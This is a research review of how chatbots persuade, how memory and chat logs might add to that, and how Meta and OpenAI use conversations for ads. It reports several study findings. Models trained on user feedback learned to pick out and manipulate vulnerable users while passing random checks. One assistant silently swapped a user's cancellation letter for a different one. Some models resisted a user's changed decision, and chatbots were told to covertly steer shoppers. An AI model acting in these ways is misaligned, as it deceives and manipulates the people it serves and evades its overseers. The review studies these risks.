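The reward model is the closest these experiments came to using conversation logs for training. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on the 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to predict, partway through a conversation, how persuasive the whole conversation would be.

In new conversations, the chatbot drafted each reply 12 times, or 20 times in the third experiment, and the draft that the reward model predicted would work best was sent. The chatbot itself did not change.

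On two freely downloadable Llama models, this method added 2.32 points. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, matching or beating the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use the method to build strong persuaders. However, the setup they tested needed more computing power than the small chatbot alone, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o and scored a dozen drafts for every reply.

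The team also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. That added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. Some of those conversations probably looked successful because the participant was easy to persuade, in which case copying the chatbot's wording would help little. The reward model had the advantage of learning from failed conversations too.

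This is the best evidence that pooled logs can matter more than an individual profile, because the same researchers measured both. For the Llama models, the reward model's gain was about five times the average gain from personal information. The evidence is much weaker for the leading commercial models. The reward model's gain for them was 0.63 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.0 (calculated from the P value of 0.003), which covers most of the plausible range for personalization. The researchers suspect that the replies commercial models draft are too similar for choosing among them to matter much. They also think a reward model would do better if it could choose among replies written under different instructions, but they did not try this.

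Ordinary logs lack the opinion ratings that made these conversations useful for training, but an operator could collect ratings by having its chatbot argue for a position and then asking users what they think. The UK institute's policy bars sharing conversation transcripts with third parties, partly because they contain personal data and partly because transcripts labelled with their results could help others train persuasive models.

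### More claims, and more false ones

The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

The claims also became less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 of them, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not. But the March 2025 GPT-4o's share fell to 62% when it was told to use facts, from 78% under other instructions. Using the reward model reduced the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points. OpenAI's newer GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the older, less persuasive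 version.

The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI's own summary, suggests that a model producing many claims eventually runs out of reliable facts and turns to weaker material.

The researchers also looked at the 500 conversations that combined the model, instructions, training and personal data that should have been most persuasive. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had started out opposed. Each contained about 22 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, so a participant met six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. Keeping people's logs private would do little to protect them from this kind of persuasion,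 because it needs almost no knowledge of the listener.

### Tailored messages in American politics

Two American studies are broadly consistent with the UK result, though neither could have established it alone. In May 2024, Argyle, Busby and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against people's existing views in two experiments, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). One, with 1,862 people, was about immigration, and the other, with 1,819, was about teachers bringing their political views into the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, while others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to them using details such as their age, religion, income, occupation, city and party. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these details without mentioning them.

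Most versions moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message was not clearly more persuasive than the generic one. A profile should help most with a single message, since the writer can't learn anything from the reader's replies. Some participants instead had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which also had their details, but this was no more persuasive than one generic message.

About 310 people read each kind of message in each of Argyle and colleagues' experiments, enough to reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points but almost certainly too few to detect a gain of 0.43. Their results are evidence against the large effects that campaign consultants promise, but not against a small one. Their finding on conversations conflicts with the UK experiments, in which talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message from it. The American conversations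 were short and used an older model, GPT-4.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots during real election campaigns. According to Vargiu and Nai, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. The researchers told the model to stay respectful and factual, and to fit its arguments to the participant's stated political preferences. Support for its candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the increase remained a month later. On a less familiar question, a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits.

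Those figures cover the whole conversation, so they don't show what tailoring contributed. Lin and colleagues' comparison of 27 tactics is more useful. Supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success, while emotional appeals did less well. This agrees with the UK finding that the content of an argument mattered more than fitting it to the listener. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and a chatbot that hid its purpose might do better or worse.

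### AI against expert persuaders

The UK institute's next study compared AI with people whose work or hobby is persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI side used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions to argue from facts. On political opinions, the AI beat every group of humans:

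| Human persuaders | Number | Humans' effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They still lost to the AI after coaching in which the researchers let them practice against it and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

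The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, open questions or the other person's values did no better than those who relied on facts.

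These large effects mostly faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the political conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the 2024–25 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In fundraising, the AI persuaded people to give much more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than the canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

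A persuader who wants a lasting change therefore probably has to raise the topic again. Stored conversations could help with that even if they add little to any one argument, because they would show a chatbot what it had already said and whether the user had drifted back toward their earlier view. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, and they list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

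### Learning to find the susceptible few

The pooled average of 0.43 points doesn't rule out large effects on a few people. It would be the same if personalization added 21.5 points for 2% of participants and nothing for everyone else.

An older experiment shows how a model could learn to single out such people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to win approval from users simulated by other language models, much as a company might train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up ratings. The chatbots learned to manipulate users when doing so earned better ratings, though nobody had told them to. In one widely reported example, a chatbot acting as a therapist told a recovering addict to take a small dose of methamphetamine to get through the week.

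Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such behavior, the models learned to recognize those users from the conversation and manipulate them, while treating everyone else properly. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Further safety training, and using another model to filter out harmful replies during training, helped in some cases but in others produced subtler manipulation.

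Training use and profile use overlap in this experiment. The models learned from many simulated users' feedback which people to treat differently, then identified them from what they wrote, without a stored profile. A log of past conversations would give such a model more evidence about who is susceptible. The simulated users were much simpler than real people, and the researchers built the vulnerable ones to reward manipulation, so the results can't be used to estimate how often deployed chatbots do this.

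### Political opinions and private decisions

The strongest reason to doubt that the UK result applies to chat logs is that it concerns public policy rather than private decisions. The facts about a housing policy are the same for everyone, so a good general argument exists and a profile can only adjust it. But a chatbot used to persuade a nurse to accept extra shifts has few arguments to make without information about the nurse's debts, sleep and children. Personal information could matter much more for private decisions, both for honest advice and for manipulation.

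The experiments also used a handful of accurate, directly relevant survey answers, whereas a log of months of conversation is mostly irrelevant and sometimes out of date. But a log can reveal what someone fears or is ashamed of and how they reacted to earlier advice, which the nine facts did not cover. Argyle and colleagues accept that some hard-to-obtain information might make tailoring more effective than it was with the demographic details they used. Testing that directly would require experiments with people's real conversation histories.

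The volunteers also had no history with the chatbot they were talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from someone the reader already knows can be unusually effective, and suggest that AI might not beat persuaders whom people trust. But someone who has confided in the same chatbot for a year may trust it in that way. The researchers also doubt that many people would sit through a long policy debate with an AI unless they were paid. A chatbot's regular users already come back to it for their own reasons, so it has less trouble getting their attention.

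## Trials of assistants that remember their users

The conversations in the UK experiments lasted minutes, but several other trials have run for days or weeks with assistants that remember earlier conversations. In these trials, memory made chatbots seem more personal and slightly more like friends, but it did not clearly make people more willing to follow the chatbots' advice. None of the trials gave a chatbot someone's existing chat log and told it to change that person's mind.

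### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The topics included setting boundaries and repairing a strained relationship. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions:

- The control version kept nothing from one day to the next.
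- The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, updated at the end of each day.
- The survey version received a description of the person based on a questionnaire about their background, personality, life events and hobbies, which took about 26 minutes to fill in.

Participants rated the memory and survey versions as much more personalized than the control, but felt no closer to them. Closeness grew over the week in every group, and the average scores were 4.16 for the control, 4.18 for the memory version and 4.22 for the survey version. Personalization also made no detectable difference to how competent or useful people found the chatbot, or to how much they regretted sharing information with it.

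After the last session, participants looked for unusual uses for a household object, with suggestions from the AI. Some of the suggestions were impossible, and participants believed that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. Neither personalized version led people to accept more of the impossible suggestions. The memory group did accept, on average, about half a plausible suggestion more than the control group (P = 0.027), though accepting a plausible suggestion isn't a mistake. The difference is also weak evidence of influence, because the researchers made many such side comparisons without correcting for their number, and about one in 20 would pass the usual cutoff by chance.

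On the first day, people with either personalized version were less inclined to follow its advice than people with the control version. The researchers suggest that a chatbot may seem presumptuous if it appears to know its user before they have built any rapport. That could explain the result for the survey version, but the memory version had no stored memories on the first day. Its instructions about how to personalize are a likelier cause, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. Over the week, the gap with the control group narrowed for the survey group but did not detectably narrow for the memory group.

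Memory may have encouraged people to reveal more. The three groups described their conversations as equally intimate, but the number of disclosures the researchers counted in the messages grew faster in the memory group. It averaged 3.34, against 3.04 in the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.052). If this effect is real, memory leads users to put more personal details in the log without noticing, which would help anyone who later wanted to use the log against them.

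The trial could easily have missed a small effect. Akbulut and colleagues planned it to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). If opinions on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, a difference of that size would be 7.5 points, about 17 times the gain from personal information in the UK experiments. The chatbot also had no position to argue for, so the trial mainly shows what memory does in an assistant that is trying to help.

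### A month with the same chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers mainly wanted to know what happens when a chatbot behaves like a friend, so they adjusted the internals of a Llama model to make some versions warmer and others colder. They also gave half the participants a chatbot with memory, which received summaries of their earlier conversations, including facts about them, their preferences and emotions, and the advice it had already given.

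Participants noticed when the chatbot had memory. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember previous conversations, people whose chatbot had memory gave an average answer of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those whose chatbot did not. But Kirk and colleagues detected no effect of memory on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social wellbeing.

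On a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend", memory moved people's ratings of the chatbot 3.0 points toward friend, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 5.5. It also made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious. The chatbot's manner had a larger effect on how friendly it seemed, with warmer versions scoring 14.5 points closer to friend than colder ones. Even among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warmer version rated it 13.2 points more personalized. An operator may therefore be able to make users feel known without storing much about them.

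Users could find a chatbot's arguments more persuasive if they see it as a friend, and this trial came close to testing that. Half the participants debated British policies with an AI that always argued in favor, and rated their support for the policy before and after each debate. The main results cover appeal, attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI, but do not compare the change in support with and without memory. That comparison would be useful, though limited, because the chatbot remembered only conversations from the study and participants could pick a different policy each time.

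In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians talk to one of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, once a week for four weeks. Each person kept the same model and topic (climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation). After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original view. They also said how they would divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

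Other researchers can use these data to see whether reported opinion change grows or fades over four conversations, and whether it varies with personality or trust in AI. The data can't show what memory adds, because the study varied the model and the topic but didn't compare chatbots with and without memory. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the chatbots' effect is also hard to separate from changes that would have happened anyway. People don't always judge accurately how much their own opinions have moved. The models were instructed to point out fallacies in the participant's opening argument and keep to the topic, and weren't assigned a position to promote. Fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final data, and those willing to debate an AI four times may be unusually open to it.

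### Answers framed in the user's own background

An assistant can also use what it knows about someone too openly. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in Britain to judge a budget for the risks of a fictional flood barrier. Participants read a recommendation from experts, then talked to an assistant, running on GPT-5.4, that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same counterarguments with everyone.

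For half the participants, the assistant said it would explain things "based on your background in" their job, field of study or hobby, and then used analogies from that field. Its tone also varied. The warm version praised the participant's questions and used emojis, while the neutral version did neither. The researchers measured persuasion by how far participants' confidence in the experts fell on a scale from 0 to 100.

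The neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Framing its answers around the user's background made it about 7 points less persuasive, and so did making it warm. A warm assistant that also used the user's background was only 3.6 points less persuasive than the neutral one, and that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.29). Personal references may have seemed more natural from a warm assistant than from a neutral one.

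The framing may also have diluted the argument, because it made the answers about 21 words longer without adding information about the budget. When the researchers accounted for length and readability, the separate effects of framing and warmth were no longer significant, although the interaction between them remained. People's decisions did not detectably differ between versions. In every version, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

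These results are evidence against clumsy tailoring more than against tailoring in general. In the debates discussed earlier, GPT-4 could choose different arguments for different people without mentioning their personal details, and an assistant with a chat log could do the same. Yazan and colleagues also note that only one of the four experiments in Lin and colleagues' election research included an untailored chatbot, and that experiment found no significant difference between the tailored and untailored versions.

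### How a history changes the assistant

Memory can affect users indirectly, by changing how the assistant treats them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with real conversations. Thirty-eight American students asked a chatbot their everyday questions for two weeks, an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice about personal conflicts, with and without information from these conversations, and checked whether the advice included any criticism of the person asking.

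A memory profile of the student increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user too much, by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. Some of the effect may have little to do with the individual user, since Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when given invented conversations that were not the student's. The study measured the models' answers, not their effect on the students. An assistant that flatters users it remembers might reinforce their views rather than change them, though it might also earn trust that a persuader could use later.

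A shared history can make some assistants less likely to comply when users change their minds. In *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), six models each held long conversations with a simulated executive about an employee the executive had removed. The executive then asked for a letter that went against the view they had reached together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the letter in only 4 of 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. Without the earlier conversation, the five models that Yang retested, including Claude, wrote the letter every time.

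Yang then tested how such resistance affects people. In a fictional exercise, 360 Americans worked with a scripted assistant on a letter supporting an investment in a startup, then decided to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. When the assistant simply wrote it, 88% sent it. When the assistant first questioned the decision by citing the participant's own strongest reason for investing, 47% sent it. When it questioned the decision without citing anything they had told it, 55% sent it. The 8-point difference between the two challenges could easily be due to chance (interval −25 to +9 points), so there is no clear evidence that using the shared history made the challenge more effective.

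In another version, the assistant silently replaced the cancellation with a letter that only suspended the investment. Three-quarters of participants sent it, although they could read the text first. Eleven of those 45 still said afterward that they wanted to cancel. Participants rated this assistant as no more likely to question their decision than the one that obeyed. No money was at stake, and many people changed their minds even when the assistant obeyed, so the rate could be much lower for a real investment. But an assistant that drafts users' letters could influence them this way without knowing anything about them.

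### Predicting which arguments will work

A long history should be most useful to a persuader who can pick out the parts that bear on the argument at hand. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, built a system for this using r/ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The forum therefore provides a public record of which arguments worked on whom. The system predicts whether a reply will earn a delta in four steps:

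1. A language model reads the new post and writes a search query about something the post leaves out, such as whether its author values individual autonomy above collective benefit in healthcare.
2. A search tool finds the author's earlier posts and comments that best match the query.
3. Another model condenses them into a short profile.
4. A final model reads the post, the reply and the profile, and predicts whether the reply will succeed.

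Park and colleagues trained the first and third steps by favoring queries and profiles that led to correct predictions. When Llama 3.3 70B made the final prediction, its F1 score rose from 0.33 without history to 0.47 with the system's profiles.

The gain is smaller on another of their measures. Llama ranked a random successful reply above a random unsuccessful one 65% of the time without the history and 68% of the time with it. For GPT-4o mini, adding the history lowered this figure from 64% to 63%. Several older methods of summarizing a person's history made GPT-4o mini's F1 score much worse than having no history. A persuader who collects everything about someone may therefore do worse than one who ignores their past.

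The system only predicts the results of arguments people had already made. A persuader could use it to draft several replies and send the one most likely to work on a particular person, but Park and colleagues did not try this.

A University of Zurich team did try to use people's past posts on the same forum, though more crudely. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how the team posted AI-written replies between November 2024 and March 2025. For some posts, a model first inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. Replies that used these guesses earned a delta 18.0% of the time (interval 13% to 25%), and replies based on the post alone 16.8% (12% to 23%). With only 478 posts across three versions of the system, the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The model also reduced each history to five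 demographic traits, discarding the details about values and experience that Park and colleagues' system looks for.

The forum's users did not know they were part of an experiment. Reddit threatened to sue the researchers, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, and The Decoder reported that the team had decided not to publish its results in full.

*MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance sales agent with a memory designed specifically for persuasion. The agent talks to the same customers every year for about a decade and records which appeals worked on each customer and why, how the customer's trust changed and what concessions they made. Its replies scored 4.10 and 4.74 out of 5 for persuasive appeal with two different underlying models. But the customers were 60 simulated personas, whose lines came mostly from a language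 model and sometimes from human writers, so the scores can't show that the agent would sell more insurance to real people. The design is still a reason for some concern, since an operator could build similar records from ordinary logs.

### What users gain from memory

People often like being remembered, even when it has little measurable effect on them. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) tested a stress-management chatbot that remembered data from a wearable device, including how users' bodily measurements had changed. About 41% of its users praised its memory or its use of their data, and they found the chatbot more personal. One person in the comparison group wished their chatbot could find patterns of stress in past conversations. The two groups rated the chatbots' recommendations about the same.

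In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people used an emotional-support chatbot for 14 days, and their average rating of its helpfulness rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Their opening messages got about 3% shorter each day, perhaps because the chatbot's memory spared them from explaining their situation again. But they were also getting used to how the chatbot responded, so memory may explain only part of these changes.

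### The missing experiment

No published trial seems to have tested whether an AI persuader changes people's minds more when it has their own chatbot histories. The Zurich team used public posts, and Kirk and colleagues used conversations held during their study. Jain and colleagues used real chats, but measured only the models' answers.

A trial could fill this gap by recruiting regular chatbot users who agree to donate their histories, as several privacy studies have done. It would need four groups, all with the same model:

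- One group discusses a neutral topic, as a control.
- Another talks to a persuader that knows nothing about them.
- A third talks to a persuader that can search their own history.
- The last talks to a persuader that has a stranger's history, to show whether any gain comes from knowing the person or merely from giving the model more text.

Participants should not know which group they are in. The topics should include private decisions, such as whether to change jobs or buy a subscription, as well as public policy. The researchers would also need to measure opinions again months later, because an effect that fades quickly matters much less than one that lasts.

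The size of the trial depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a difference, each group needs about 16*s*²/*d*² people, where *s* is the standard deviation of their ratings and *d* is the difference in points. If *s* is 20, detecting a 3-point gain from the history takes about 700 people per group, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 6,400. A gain as small as the 0.43 points in the UK experiments would take almost 35,000. A trial with a few thousand donors could therefore detect the effect of real histories if it is large, but not if it is as small as the effect of the survey answers.

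Even a large trial would probably underestimate what an unscrupulous operator could do, because researchers would have to limit what the persuader could say about someone's grief or debts.

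## Advertising inside chatbots

Advertising is the most developed commercial use of chat logs to influence the people who wrote them. Meta and OpenAI each run a chatbot with more than a billion users, and both already use what people type into it to choose the ads they see. Using a conversation to choose an ad is much milder than having the chatbot argue for the product, and the evidence suggests that most of the persuasive power comes from the chatbot's arguments.

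### How Meta uses AI conversations

On December 16, 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, started using people's typed and spoken conversations with its AI to personalize their ads and feeds. In its announcement, Meta (2025) gives the example of someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. Meta adds this information to what it already has, such as likes and follows, according to Reuters' *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (2025).

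*Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads* (Hersey and Figueiredo, 2025) reported that the company had confirmed before the launch that people who used Meta AI could not opt out of this use of their conversations. Meta initially excluded users in the UK, the EU and South Korea, but hoped to extend the change everywhere. It also excluded conversations from before December 16, according to Fortune (2025), so something a user told Meta AI in 2024 should not affect their ads. Conversations with Meta AI on WhatsApp influence what people see in Meta's other apps only if they have linked their accounts.

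Meta says it does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people ads. This list closely follows the categories that the GDPR specially protects. It omits debt, divorce and loneliness, which a manipulative seller could exploit. The promise also covers only ads, not the posts and videos that Meta recommends.

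In June 2026 Meta announced that it would also use what other businesses tell it about people's activity to personalize its AI's answers (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*). Meta AI could therefore draw on something a user did on a shop's website but never mentioned in a chat. Users can turn this personalization off, but Meta still collects the data.

### How OpenAI chooses ads for ChatGPT

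OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 with American adults on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans. By October it had extended them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads are labeled and appear below ChatGPT's answers. People on the Plus, Pro, business and education plans don't see any.

*Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported at the end of August that ChatGPT chose ads using the current conversation and the user's rough location and device, and did not use earlier chats or memories unless the user opted in. This matches OpenAI's terms for Europe, where ads were just arriving. Elsewhere, the ad system can also use past chats and memory when ad personalization is on, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Testing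 ads in ChatGPT* (2026) already listed past chats among the information used to match ads in the first American test.

Users can turn off all ad personalization, or only the use of past chats and memory. OpenAI doesn't say whether these settings are on by default, but a screenshot on its help page shows both on. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, which also covers the UK, requires the company to get users' consent before using their past chats to personalize ads. The company initially did not offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

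| | Meta AI | ChatGPT outside Europe | ChatGPT in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the ads appear | Facebook and Instagram | Below ChatGPT's answers | Below ChatGPT's answers |
| Conversations used | Those since December 16, 2025 | The current one, plus past chats and memory if personalization is on | The current one, plus past chats if the user consents and personalization is available |
| User's choice | No opt-out at launch, except by not using Meta AI | Can turn personalization off | Must agree to personalization first |
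| Sensitive topics | Meta does not use them to choose ads | OpenAI shows no ads near them | OpenAI shows no ads near them |

OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, but it does not promise on its help page to keep a past chat about an illness from affecting the ad below a later question about holidays. Meta does make that promise for the topics on its list. OpenAI shows no ads in temporary chats or to accounts it believes belong to people under 18.

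OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as how many people clicked, and not users' chats, memories, names or email addresses. Advertisers describe their product and bid for a place, and OpenAI's system matches ads to users. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that infers what a user wants over several messages and runs the auction. Advertisers therefore pay for the results of profiling that OpenAI does itself, which protects users from a careless or malicious advertiser but not from OpenAI.

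### OpenAI's reasons and its critics' case

OpenAI mainly argues that free chatbots are expensive to run and that ads let people who can't pay use better ones. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation. The company also argues that ads can be useful in a chatbot because people arrive with a goal and explain their priorities and constraints. It promises that ads never influence ChatGPT's answers and that it does not try to maximize the time people spend on ChatGPT. In March it reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but gave no figures.

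The campaign group Privacy International made much of the case against chatbot ads before ChatGPT had any. *From chatbots to adbots*, which it published in November 2024, warned that chat logs would attract advertisers because users reveal highly personal things in them, for example when they ask about their health. OpenAI was then saying that it had no interest in putting ads in ChatGPT, but Privacy International advised readers to be sceptical, since search engines and Facebook had also started without ads. OpenAI has since introduced them, which is a good reason not to treat a company's present advertising terms as permanent.

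More recent criticism concerns data sharing between OpenAI and its advertising partners. According to the trade publication PPC Land, under the US privacy policy of April 30, 2026, OpenAI receives purchase data from advertisers and shares some user information with marketing partners. EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* calls the new sharing, which includes device identifiers of users who don't opt out, a departure from OpenAI's promise never to sell users' data to advertisers. This seems slightly unfair, because EMARKETER acknowledges that the policy doesn't permit sales, and sharing an identifier is very different from sharing a conversation. But advertisers might get more than an operator's promises cover, since trackers on some chatbot sites have also sent out parts of conversations.

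OpenAI also has a strong financial reason to make its ads more effective. It aimed for $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). At the end of August, ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, as OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported, which was far too slow to meet the 2026 goal. With 1.2 billion weekly users, the two goals equal about $2 and $83 per user per year. More users and more ads could close some of that gap, but advertisers would also have to pay much more for each person they reach, which they will do only if the ads sell more.

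### Steering readers toward sponsored books

The ads that Meta and OpenAI describe are separate from the chatbot's answers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested the effect of a chatbot that promotes products in its answers. In early 2026, they had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books choose one from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles, which they expected to receive. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so these were no better or more suitable than the others, and people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time.

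Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the simplest chatbot version, sponsored books came first but had neutral descriptions. In the other three, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. In one of these they also labelled the sponsored books, and in another they told the model to hide what it was doing.

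Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. The detection score in this table is the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed nothing:

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
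| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot produced only a 4.4-point increase on its own, which could easily be chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points. The researchers found no significant differences between the five models, so the result did not depend on one company's model.

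Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, and they were usually right about which books it favored. When the model was instructed to hide its intent, 14.6% noticed. Hiding the persuasion also made it less effective, so a seller would lose some sales by avoiding detection. The covert chatbot still got far more people to choose a sponsored book than the search page did.

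The models praised the sponsored books and described them at greater length, by an average of 67 words in the openly persuasive version. They also talked down the other books by adding warnings or describing them flatly. These two tactics were the best predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book. Presenting a sponsored book as a good fit for the reader was a weaker predictor. The researchers let the models choose their own tactics, so these are only correlations. For example, the chatbot might have been more enthusiastic when a reader seemed interested in a sponsored book.

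None of this required a stored profile, so deleting all their old chatbot conversations would not have protected the participants. They filled in a short survey and then shopped, typically taking about 11 minutes in total. To get a recommendation, they had to tell the chatbot what they liked to read, which gave it enough information to make a sponsored book sound suitable.

The 61.2% is probably higher than the figure would be for more important purchases. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 instead of the book, between 61% and 70% took the dollar, although the average book in the catalog cost $7.40. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as the others, which the researchers take as a sign that it had really convinced them. But most participants may also have cared little which book they got, and people with weak preferences are easy to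 steer. The researchers had also asked participants not to look the books up online, whereas someone choosing a mortgage would probably look up the options.

A real advertiser would try to reach people who might want its products anyway, rather than promoting them at random, and Salvi and colleagues expect that this could make the persuasion stronger. The experiment covered a single session, so it can't show whether shoppers would learn to distrust a chatbot that kept recommending disappointing books. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, most people who had kept a book still kept it. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group and by 1.2 points in the search group.

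### Why the labels barely helped

Labels are the usual remedy for hidden advertising. In this experiment, a plain warning and plain labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors give a 95% interval of roughly −12 to +1 points, so labels may have helped somewhat. Even with a 12-point drop, nearly half the participants would still have chosen a sponsored book. The researchers ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so small differences between the groups could also have affected the comparison.

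The detection score of 35.1% is hard to interpret for the labelled version, because someone who saw the labels might reasonably have decided that an openly sponsored recommendation was not biased, and would then have scored zero. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but judged the chatbot's advice no differently.

The models' tactics suggest another reason. A label on a sponsored book is a cue to be careful with the praise for it, but much of the steering seems to have happened in the descriptions of the other books, which had no label. A shopper who discounted everything the chatbot wrote about the sponsored thriller could still have believed its warning that the rival thriller was slow.

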